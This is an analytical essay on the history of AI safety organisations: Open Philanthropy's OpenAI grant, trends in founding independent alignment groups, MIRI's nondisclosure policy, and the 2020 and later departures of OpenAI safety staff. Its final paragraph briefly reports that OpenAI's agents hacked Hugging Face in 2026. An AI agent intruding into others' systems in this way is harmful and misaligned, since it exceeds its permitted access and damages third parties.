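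The first evidence contradicted Hoffman's claim about money. Open Philanthropy more than doubled MIRI's yearly funding within months of his post, so the grant to OpenAI did not crowd out MIRI, the group he was most worried about. Open Philanthropy was also in no danger of running out of money. Constantin noted that it had been advising its main donors not to spend their fortune quickly. Hoffman's claim about talent is harder to test because it depends on what people would otherwise have joined or founded.

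### Did the board seat pay off?

Open Philanthropy planned to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and to review the grant in more depth after three years. Tax filings list Karnofsky as an unpaid director from 2017 to 2021, so he stayed on the board beyond the original term. They also show that contributions to the OpenAI nonprofit fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021, too little to include a renewal on the same scale. By then, OpenAI had set up a company that could take money from investors.

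Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that OpenAI had helped to speed up AI, leaving less time to prepare, but called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also said the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

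He is quoted in one garbled transcript as saying that he doesn't look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The two halves contradict each other, but he was defending the grant, so he most likely meant that it was one of the better ones.

He is not a neutral judge, because Daniela Amodei, whom he has since married, is president of Anthropic and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. More importantly, his answer gave no example of a decision that his board seat had changed, although Open Philanthropy had promised to look for such examples.

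## Did the move into labs slow the founding of independent organisations?

From 2016 to 2020, while OpenAI and DeepMind were building their safety teams, people founded about three independent organisations for technical alignment research, compared with about 24 from 2021 to 2024. The timing fits Hoffman's fear that OpenAI would draw talent away from independent groups, but several other things changed around 2020, and the labs' hiring probably explains only a small part of the difference.

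### Counting the foundings

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists founding dates for many AI safety organisations. Its compiler searched for technical AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. The count below includes every organisation on the list whose main work is technical research on making AI safe, unless it belongs to a frontier lab, a university or a government. It includes companies as well as nonprofits, but excludes lone researchers and groups that mainly forecast AI progress or defend AI systems against attackers. The table adds Ought, which the list omits.

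The last two columns count university groups and "support bodies", which mainly fund, train or assist researchers. Some of these come from Timelines Wiki.

| Year | Independent organisations | Number | University groups | Support bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | GoodAI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2015 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | CORAL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | Ought | 1 | 2 | 1 |
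| 2019 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | EleutherAI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | Aligned AI, Apart Research, Center for AI Safety, Conjecture, Dovetail Research, FAR AI | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | Apollo Research, Cadenza Labs, Meaning Alignment Institute, METR, Orthogonal, Timaeus | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | Aether, CaML, Contramont, Decode Research, Goodfire, Guide Labs, Luthien, Simplex, Tilde, Transluce | 10 | 1 | 0 |

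Some of the list's early dates can't be right. It gives 2016 for Truthful AI, Owain Evans's group, but an early staff page from Ought shows that Evans was a postdoctoral researcher at FHI before he joined Ought. It also gives 2016 for David Krueger's group at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt's group. Krueger was still at an institute in Montreal in 2020, and Steinhardt was a student at Stanford in 2016. The table leaves out all three groups. The 2017 date for CORAL, a two-person group doing mathematical research like MIRI's, is also doubtful, because Timelines Wiki is meant to cover the launch of every AI safety organisation but has no entry for CORAL that year.

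The list may also miss early organisations that had closed or shrunk by 2025, as Ought had, so the true number for 2016 to 2020 could be somewhat higher than three.

On this count, the rate rose tenfold, from 0.6 foundings a year in 2016–2020 to 6 a year in 2021–2024. A broader count, which dates Redwood to 2019 and adds the Median Group, the university groups and the support bodies, gives 13 foundings in the first period and 38 in the second. That is a rise from 2.6 a year to 9.5, a little under fourfold. Redwood announced itself in October 2021, but according to Timelines Wiki two of its people seem to have been working there since 2019. The Median Group, which included two former MIRI researchers, began in early 2018, but its work on AI was mostly about forecasting.

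Some increase was likely because the field was growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year from 2010 to 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are four and a half years apart, and 24% annual growth over that time is a factor of about 2.6. Ordinary growth can therefore account for much of the rise on the broad count, but only a small part of the tenfold rise on the narrow one. This check is rough, because the 24% partly reflects the same surge it is meant to explain. University groups went from one a year to two and a half, close to what ordinary growth would produce, so the unusual increase was in independent organisations.

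The labs' hiring did not cause a visible fall in the founding of independent organisations, because only one had been founded in 2014 and 2015. If the hiring did harm, it delayed a rise in foundings.

### Ought

Of the three organisations founded between 2016 and 2020, Ought most resembled something a lab's safety researcher might have started. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, was a Stanford researcher with a doctorate in cognitive science. He wanted to use machine learning to help people think through hard questions. Ought's early work was on amplification, the method of splitting up such questions.

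Stuhlmüller seems to have raised money without much difficulty. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* describes a $525,000 grant made in May 2018. Together with a separate grant from Christiano, it would let Ought hire a few people. Open Philanthropy considered the research important and neglected, and did not expect it to produce many academic papers. It also wrote that Christiano was excited by the plan and that "we trust his judgement". A founder without a friend among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers might have found it harder to raise money.

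Language models could not yet do the tasks Ought cared about, so Ought used people instead. In its main experiments, paid contractors played an honest expert, a malicious expert and a judge who had to decide between them. If the arrangement worked with people, researchers could later try AI systems in the same roles.

In February 2020 Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.6 million, and Christiano, who was still at OpenAI and sat on Ought's three-member board, gave $900,000. Ought's staff page from about this time lists seven people, including an intern. A small independent group could therefore raise several million dollars and hire a team while the labs were recruiting, with help from one of the labs' best-known researchers.

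Ought, the clearest independent founding of the period, later built Elicit, an AI research assistant. In 2023 it sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of its staff moved there, leaving little of the nonprofit. The company had raised $9 million. A board of Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, none of whom had a financial interest in the company, made the decision. Ought (2023) explained that the company could raise money and grow more easily, and that the nonprofit expected to do very little for the next few years.

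### MIRI's expansion

MIRI was founded long before 2016 and is not in the count, but it shows what an independent organisation could do while competing with the labs. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it announced that it would explore new research directions that involved building software, alongside its mathematical agenda. MIRI set out to hire ten more research staff by the end of 2019.

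MIRI hired three researchers in 2018. By December 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the research team to 20.

A lack of money was not holding back the founding of independent organisations. An independent organisation had to compete for people, but it could do so with enough donations. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports that it raised just over $5.1 million that year and spent about $3.75 million, having planned to spend $2.8 million. It spent about $170,000 on nine interns who stayed for an average of two and a half months, or roughly $7,600 per intern per month. MIRI said it would otherwise have had a much harder time attracting interns, especially engineers, because they had other opportunities. It also raised the salaries of some staff whom it had been paying well below market rates.

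In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that new results would stay private unless MIRI decided to release them. One reason was that MIRI wanted to work faster, and it thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time and help few of them. It also worried that its ideas might help other people build powerful AI.

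The *2018 Update* illustrates this worry with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower limit, so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes the calculation safer but never faster. Probability theory helped researchers invent modern image classifiers, which nobody could have predicted when the theory was new. MIRI should widely share any alignment discovery that resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing one that resembled probability theory might speed up AI. MIRI thought it very hard to know in advance which kind a discovery would be. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

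The policy made MIRI's work harder for outsiders to assess, and MIRI later listed it as one possible reason for its disappointing fundraiser in 2019. It may also have discouraged people from founding organisations in MIRI's tradition, because they would have had less recent work to build on. But MIRI was still bringing people into the field. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers. One participant from that year joined MIRI full time, four became interns there, and several more later joined other safety organisations.

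In *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, said the research directions begun in 2017, which were behind the expansion, had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. According to the same update, MIRI had reported steady progress a year earlier, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. The labs had little to do with the failure, since MIRI had found the money and nearly all the staff it wanted.

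Soares did not treat every researcher at a lab as a loss. In the 2018 update, he called Christiano "a top-tier researcher" who was at OpenAI taking a direct approach to the core problems.

### Did the labs absorb the likely founders?

If the labs absorbed people who would otherwise have founded organisations, at least some recruits should have started projects before they joined and founded organisations after they left. Christiano fits this pattern well. In 2014, while still a doctoral student, he launched AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI, with Katja Grace. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, and by 26 April he had announced ARC, a nonprofit with no other members at the time. He might well have founded it sooner if he had not joined OpenAI.

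He stayed involved in the independent sector in between, though. Besides his work for Ought, he funded a $5,000 prize for alignment research in 2017. He has also said that he joined OpenAI because empirical work needed someone to start it. Without the job, he might have spent those four years on theory at a university.

The other recruits are weaker evidence that joining the labs slowed the founding of independent organisations. Amodei, Olah and Irving came from Google and might otherwise have stayed there. Krakovna had already co-founded a nonprofit before she joined DeepMind, and she has never left to start another. Ziegler said he had no research plan of his own when he joined OpenAI.

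The thirteen recruits listed earlier founded very few of the later organisations. Christiano founded ARC, and Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests what AI models can do. Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, but it builds frontier models, so it does not count as independent. If ARC and METR had both started before 2021, the first period would have had five foundings instead of three, and the second 22 instead of 24. The yearly rate would still have risen more than fivefold.

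That calculation leaves out the labs' less famous employees, some of whom might have started groups if they had not joined. A single successful empirical nonprofit in 2017 might also have trained people who went on to found others. But the labs provided this kind of training too. Christiano and Barnes started their organisations after several years at OpenAI, and the experience probably made them better at it. The labs may therefore have delayed a few foundings but also improved them.

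Employers other than the labs could also hire people who might otherwise have founded organisations. Buck Shlegeris, who later helped to run Redwood, was working at MIRI in 2019.

The labs also kept hiring after 2020. DeepMind's safety teams grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic became a large new employer, yet people founded more independent organisations than ever. If lab hiring had been the main obstacle, the founding of new organisations should have slowed. But the number of people who wanted to work on AI safety was also rising, so the comparison isn't decisive.

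### Did funders prefer labs and universities?

Open Philanthropy's largest early grants went to OpenAI and to CHAI at Berkeley. If this preference kept people from founding independent groups, such groups should have struggled to raise money, and people should have founded more of them once donors gave more.

The independent groups that existed mostly got funding. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Ought twice, with a larger grant each time, and in February 2020 it gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, MIRI's largest grant until then. But these groups are known partly because they raised money, so they are weak evidence about people who tried and failed.

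Beginners had a harder time raising money. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar mentions some small new groups that were forming in early 2017 to study AI strategy, and notes that most of them paid little or nothing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up that year, made many small grants, including 23 in April 2019 that totalled $923,150, or about $40,000 each. A grant of that size could support one person for some months but not a team of machine learning engineers. Anyone who wanted to build such a team needed one of the few donors willing to give hundreds of thousands of dollars to a group with no results yet.

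Money then became much easier to find. Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who had made part of his fortune in cryptocurrency, increased his giving to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mostly because the price of Ethereum had risen. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million in November 2021. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year across several causes. Six independent organisations started in 2022, up from two in 2021.

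The exchange's collapse that November ended the fund, but foundings did not fall, with six in 2023 and ten in 2024. Some of the new organisations were companies that could also raise money from investors, which would help explain this. The continued foundings also suggest that something besides donors' generosity had changed.

The best evidence on the funding explanation would be a record of proposals for alignment organisations that funders turned down between 2016 and 2020. If funders rejected many good proposals, funding would look much more important than it does now.

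### Were there enough people to lead a group?

If a shortage of leaders limited the number of new organisations, few would be founded for several years even where money was available, and then more as students and junior researchers gained experience.

Interest among beginners was already growing fast. MIRI reports that more than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer programme it helped to run in 2018, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. Someone who entered the field that summer might have been ready to lead a group by about 2022, when the number of new organisations began to rise quickly. This timing fits the record well, but there is no evidence of how many of those applicants became founders.

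MIRI was mainly looking for engineers, so its hiring is only weak evidence against a shortage of people who could lead a new group. It had deliberately chosen research that needed "skills that are a lot easier to hire for". Leading an empirical alignment group in 2017 required a much rarer combination of machine learning experience, a research plan and a willingness to manage people. The labs had hired several of the few people who had both the experience and a plan.

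A shortage of leaders therefore makes the absorption argument stronger. A lab that hired three people capable of leading such a group would have had a much larger effect if there were only five or ten of them than if there were fifty. But a shortage cannot explain everything, because founding something small did not take much experience, as Christiano and Krakovna had both shown as students.

### Did outsiders lack models to study?

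OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and within two months people outside the company were using the model to build games, websites and chatbots. Volunteers founded EleutherAI that year to make similar models that were open. From then on, a small group could study a capable language model without training one. If this access was the main influence on when organisations were founded, the number of new groups studying such models should have risen more than the number of new theoretical groups.

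That is roughly what happened. Only three of the 24 organisations founded from 2021 to 2024, ARC, Dovetail and Orthogonal, are listed as theoretical or mathematical groups. Counting CORAL, theoretical foundings rose from one in five years to three in four years, which is about a fourfold increase in the yearly rate. Foundings of all other kinds rose from two to 21 over the same periods, about a thirteenfold increase. With numbers this small, one or two misdated groups would change these rates a good deal, but the gap between the two increases is large.

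Ought is a good example, since it turned from experiments with people to building a product on language models once they were good enough.

For most of the period before 2020, however, outsiders lacked a good reason to start an empirical organisation more than they lacked access, since existing systems seemed to have so little to do with the ones that worried them. They could have afforded most of the labs' early experiments. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out, less than a decade ago training a language model took only a handful of GPUs, which a university researcher could afford. In 2017 nobody, including the labs, had a language model capable enough for the experiments that most of the new groups now run.

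### What the timing cannot settle

All four explanations predict more foundings after 2020. Within about two years, GPT-3 appeared, several of OpenAI's safety researchers left, and donors gave much more. People who had entered the field in 2017 or 2018 were becoming experienced at about the same time. ChatGPT made AI famous at the end of 2022, which probably encouraged founders regardless of what had held them back before.

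No founder or recruit discussed here has said that a lab job stopped them from starting an organisation, and none of the figures measures how many would have started one if they had not joined a lab. The claim that labs slowed the founding of independent organisations is based on timing and plausibility.

The arrival of capable models explains the most, because it accounts for both the number and the kind of organisations people founded. The shortage of experienced people and of large grants for beginners probably mattered too. The labs may have delayed ARC and perhaps one or two other organisations by a few years, which could have been a real loss because one good group mattered a lot in a field of a few dozen people. If interviews with the early recruits showed that five or six of them would have started a nonprofit without a lab job, absorption into the labs would become a much better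 explanation.

### Do labs still deprive independent groups of leaders?

Most technical safety researchers now work outside the big labs, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It estimates 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 are about 15% of the 620 people at all the active organisations it lists. Organisations that meet the counting rule above, including a few founded in 2025, employ about 230. University groups, government institutes and support bodies employ most of the rest.

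These figures are rough. The list includes Apart twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and the figure of 230 uses the lower number. For many independent organisations the list counts all staff, including non-researchers, but for each lab it counts only a guess at the number of safety staff. Its figure for Google DeepMind is at the low end of the 2024 estimates. One commenter thought the list missed dozens of organisations, and another said it left out many university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. Still, the labs would need about two and a half times as many safety researchers as the list shows to match the independent organisations.

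In early 2020, MIRI and Ought together had fewer than 30 research staff, while the two labs had at most a few dozen safety researchers. The labs then probably employed around half of the safety researchers outside universities and governments. On the 2025 figures, they employ a little over a quarter.

Starting an organisation has also become more routine. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* presents the organisations that came out of a single round of the incubator Catalyze. Eleven is more than three times the number of independent organisations in the main count for all of 2016 to 2020, though some of the 11 may not last.

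Of the 24 organisations founded from 2021 to 2024, 15 are listed with five staff or fewer, and only METR, Goodfire and Apollo clearly have more than 15 staff. Any remaining shortage of leaders is probably a shortage of people who can build a large organisation.

Ryan Kidd, who works at the training programme MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers and popular writers more status than founders. He thinks this drives would-be founders away and slows the growth of research organisations. His complaint is more about status than lab salaries, but researchers can get that status at a well-known lab. Kidd admits a conflict of interest, since he founded such an organisation himself, and calls the post "hot takes" with less support than he would like.

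One reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* replied that the most obvious founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. The reader agreed that many more people should found organisations, but thought Kidd's arguments were weak and that the best organisations came from people who had also written a lot and understood the problems well. If that is right, time spent on research, including at a lab, may be good preparation for founding something. Kidd also responds to the objection that great founders succeed without help. He accepts that many do, but points to the successful companies that came out of the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

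The labs' many job advertisements show that the labs still want safety researchers, but they don't show how many of the people hired would otherwise lead an independent group.

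## Why did so many of OpenAI's safety researchers leave around the end of 2020?

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with a few colleagues. Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark left around the same time. So did Amodei's sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, and Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who had helped build GPT-3. Some left before the new year and others as late as the spring. Paul Christiano left separately at the end of January 2021.

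These were heavy losses for such small teams. Olah led the Clarity team and Christiano led Reflection, so at least two of the four safety teams that Hernandez had described in May 2020 needed new leaders. Of the eight recruits listed earlier who joined OpenAI, Irving had already moved to DeepMind, and four of the other seven had left by early 2021.

Sources disagree about how many people left with Dario Amodei. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei says that seven people moved over together. Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* gives eleven, counting the two Amodeis. The seven were probably the founding team, and the eleven probably include people who joined them over the next few months.

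### A nonprofit with investors

When Amodei and Christiano joined OpenAI, it was a nonprofit funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise more money for computing power. The company's first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

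OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon began selling access to it through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its reply. OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product when it announced Amodei's departure. By then, Microsoft had bought an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

Amodei has rejected the obvious explanation, that people who had joined a nonprofit left because it had turned into a business. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he and his colleagues did not leave over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialisation, and that he had been involved in commercialising GPT-3 himself.

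### What OpenAI and the founders said

OpenAI mentioned only one difference between itself and the people leaving, who had told the company that their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Meanwhile, OpenAI was tying research and products more closely together. Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, took charge of research, products and partnerships. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said making AI safer was a key part of her job. She wanted to improve products people already used and learn about safe deployment in the process.

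The announcement contained no criticism of anyone. Amodei had thanked Altman at a staff meeting and told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Outsiders had so little information that the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* opens with the question of whether anyone knew what the new project was.

They left to start Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of its founders, described the company in a March 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute as a "focused research bet" by people who had worked together for years. The group was betting that AI would keep improving as models grew, and that the best way to study safety was to work on the largest models.

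Dario Amodei explained the second part with an example. As a language model gets bigger, it gets steadily better at predicting the next word, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion succeeds 70% or 80% of the time. Dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly, and researchers who studied only small models would not anticipate them. This is why people who worried about advanced AI left OpenAI to start another company that built large models.

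At OpenAI they had been making this bet inside a larger organisation with other priorities. Amodei said they wanted an organisation that could make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind. Neither of them accused OpenAI of doing anything wrong.

Amodei was more critical on a podcast with the investor Nikhil Kamath, which NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports. He said he left because he believed in scaling and doubted that OpenAI was serious about building AI responsibly. His belief in scaling explains little by itself, since he also said that OpenAI's leaders were starting to share it and ultimately went in that direction. But it does explain why his doubt about OpenAI mattered so much to him. If larger models were going to match the human brain, as he expected, a great deal depended on who was in charge of building them.

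By June 2026 he was talking mainly about trust. In a Bloomberg interview that Mint covered, he asked, without naming Altman, why anyone would argue with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

There are reasons to be cautious about both the polite accounts and the blunt ones. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Atlantic, the two sides negotiated terms for what they called "The Divorce", including how many staff Amodei could take, how long they would avoid recruiting from each other, and whether they could criticise each other in public. If they agreed to a truce, the founders would have sounded friendly in 2022 whatever they thought. By 2026, the two companies were fierce competitors preparing to go public, and Anthropic stood to benefit if people distrusted OpenAI.

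### What reporters found

Journalists have since described a much angrier split. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Kevin Roose, who wrote the Atlantic article, interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails. 龙玥 retells his findings in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

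The first serious quarrel came in late 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed a new source of money. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever considered getting it from governments. By Roose's account, their "Countries Plan" was to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other major powers. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize such an important technology from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it first. Amodei emailed them that December that the plan would make an arms race worse. According to To Vima, he thought selling AGI to Russia or China was close to treason and considered resigning.

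Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the scheme to The New Yorker as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would pay because it was afraid of what the others might buy. OpenAI disputes this, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes its reply that people only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Amodei's email is fairly good evidence that the plan was more than idle talk, since he argued against it in writing at the time.

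Amodei then came to distrust Altman. To Vima reports that in 2018 he agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge. Altman promised this, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei began keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him. For example, during GPT-3's private trial, he asked Altman which customers had been approved and received a list. According to 龙玥, he later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

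Other disputes had little to do with safety. Amodei was angry when Brockman and Altman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him, and he felt that Altman underplayed his contributions. He and his sister fought to keep Brockman off the language model project. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in 2019, he told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. The executive Altman had named as his source also denied it, and Altman then said he had never made the accusation. Altman remembers this differently and says he accused them only of political behaviour.

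Late in 2020 Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Reporting to the board would have been awkward because Holden Karnofsky, who held Open Philanthropy's seat, was married to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to do good by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the best mixture was 75% public good and 25% market.

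Roose reports that Amodei disliked OpenAI's commercial turn, while Amodei told Fridman that he had not left over commercialisation. The memo helps to reconcile these accounts, because someone who wants a company to be one quarter commercial can help to sell GPT-3 and still think that sales have too much influence. Amodei's two terms for staying suggest that control was the more immediate problem, since Altman could have reduced OpenAI's focus on products without meeting either of them.

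This evidence is mostly about Dario Amodei, so the personal quarrels explain his departure better than the others'. The others may have shared his view of Altman or followed a research leader they admired, and Olah may have wanted to work on interpretability wherever his closest colleagues were.

### Why Christiano left

Christiano did not join Anthropic. In an April 2021 Q&A, he said he had left OpenAI mainly to return to theoretical research. He also mentioned that some of his collaborators had left, and that AI policy would benefit from experts whom people did not see as partisans of a lab.

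Paul Christiano said he left mainly because he thought theoretical work suited him better, which is easy to believe because he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) within months. But the other departures also made staying less attractive to him, so his exit was not entirely independent of Dario Amodei's.

Christiano still saw value in alignment work at labs. Asked in *Do you still think that people interested in alignment research should apply* whether he still recommended OpenAI, he replied that alignment goes much better if strong teams are working on the most advanced models, learning what it takes in practice and "building social capital". One reason was that alignment might be only moderately hard, and people might still fail at it because "we just don't do a very good job during crunch time". If alignment was very hard and needed big new ideas, a lab would still need people who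 could test and apply those ideas.

The best-known alignment researcher at OpenAI left but continued to defend the case for working there. The two were consistent, because he had never claimed that theoretical research had to be done at a lab.

### How much influence had they had?

Safety researchers joined AI labs partly because they hoped to influence how the labs built AI. By 2020, those at OpenAI had been there long enough to see how much influence they had.

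The safety researchers who left had helped write OpenAI's principles. OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018, and according to To Vima, Amodei contributed more to it than Brockman did. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. Its leaders also wrote that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with the technology's effects on society, which made the argument from position company policy.

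The Charter's promise to help a rival soon became difficult to protect. OpenAI would most likely have carried it out through a merger, so during the talks over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a takeover of OpenAI. 龙玥 recounts that Altman told Amodei Microsoft would not accept this, and that Amodei doubted Altman was telling him the whole story. If Roose's account is accurate, Amodei got the promise into the Charter but could not secure the contract terms that would make it practical.

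The release of GPT-2 went better for the safety and policy staff. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because people might use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Many machine learning researchers thought the delay was excessive or suspected a publicity stunt, but few AI organisations had ever delayed a release because of possible misuse.

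Delaying the full release of GPT-2 did OpenAI little harm, since it had no product to sell. But OpenAI couldn't prevent others from building such a model for long. In August 2019, three months before the full release, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI never made GPT-3 available to download, but this is weaker evidence of the safety staff's influence, because by then keeping the model private also protected OpenAI's business. Customers would not pay for access to a model they could get for free. A cautious decision that lost the company money would be stronger evidence, but none of the decisions described here clearly fits.

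Employees may also have stopped OpenAI's plan to raise money from governments. According to PC Gamer's summary of a New Yorker article, OpenAI's leaders dropped the plan only after employees talked about quitting. 龙玥 says instead that Microsoft's arrival made it unnecessary. But Microsoft did not invest until July 2019, and OpenAI says it considered an international project only briefly, so the employees' objections seem the more likely cause. If they did stop the plan, they did it by threatening to leave, which works best for people the company badly needs.

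The safety researchers' greatest influence was on what OpenAI built. In 2017 Amodei argued in a 26-page essay, "Big Blob of Compute", that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. The essay helped push OpenAI towards large language models. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, McCandlish and Clark were co-authors, and Amodei led OpenAI's research.

This is the main complaint in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers eight people who worked together at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. Most of them had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. The critic argues that none of the group's safety research was important enough to justify the faster progress the group caused.

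In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei compared large models to a computing cluster, which a laboratory needs whatever it intends to do. He said that what matters is what people then do with the models, such as finding out how they work and changing their objectives.

That defence is much stronger if the safety researchers remain in control of the models, which they didn't at OpenAI. When Amodei and his colleagues left, OpenAI kept GPT-3 and many of the people who knew how to build its successor, and later released ChatGPT. The researchers who left used their knowledge at Anthropic, so their work on scaling ended up helping two frontier labs.

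Christiano worried less about doing harm. When asked in his 2021 Q&A to imagine that his research had turned out badly for the world, he answered that the possibility of work not mattering is usually far more important, at least for people who seriously try to do good. His point is more convincing for the experiments on debate than for GPT-3, because GPT-3 clearly did matter.

On balance, OpenAI's record in these years weakens the argument that safety researchers should join a lab to influence it. Amodei was one of the most senior people in the company and still felt unable to trust its direction. But he is only one person, and he had quarrelled badly with two of the founders. Someone who got on better with Brockman and Altman might have achieved more, or might just have objected to fewer of the company's decisions.

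### Why most of DeepMind's team stayed

No comparable group of safety researchers left DeepMind. Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah all stayed. Of the DeepMind researchers listed earlier, only Richard Ngo and Jan Leike had left by early 2021.

DeepMind's researchers were probably less likely to feel that their employer had changed. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before DeepMind had much of a safety team, so anyone who joined later knew they were working for a commercial company. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, did safety research himself. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for more independence and failed to get it. Safety researchers did not leave en masse as a result, perhaps because the dispute was with Google and did not divide people inside DeepMind.

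The researchers who left OpenAI also had a better opportunity to start a rival lab. They had just built the world's most impressive language model and could expect investors to be interested. DeepMind's safety researchers mostly worked on smaller projects and would have found it harder to raise money. All this is inference, because none of those who stayed has explained their reasons in detail.

Leike left DeepMind to lead alignment research at OpenAI, arriving within weeks of Amodei's departure. He had worked with several of the people who had just left, including Amodei and Christiano, so he was in a good position to ask them why they had left. He evidently still thought he could do useful work there. Ngo later joined OpenAI too. OpenAI lost many of its experienced safety staff at the end of 2020, but it could still recruit more.

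### The later departures from OpenAI

Leike resigned in May 2024 after more than three years at OpenAI. He said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Newsio, *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long term AI risks*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned shortly before because he had lost confidence in the company. But Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike and left the same week, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (Fortune, 2024). Brundage left that October. He had held what he called "essentially my dream job", advising OpenAI's executives and board on whether they were ready for AGI.

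Leike's complaint resembles Amodei's doubts about how serious OpenAI was, but it is more specific and easier to check, because it concerns whether the company gave his team the computers it needed. Leike also complained as he left, whereas Amodei took years to say in public that trust had been a problem.

In the newest dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, but OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them had been investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. They have asked OpenAI to keep working with independent evaluators, and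 OpenAI says it will.

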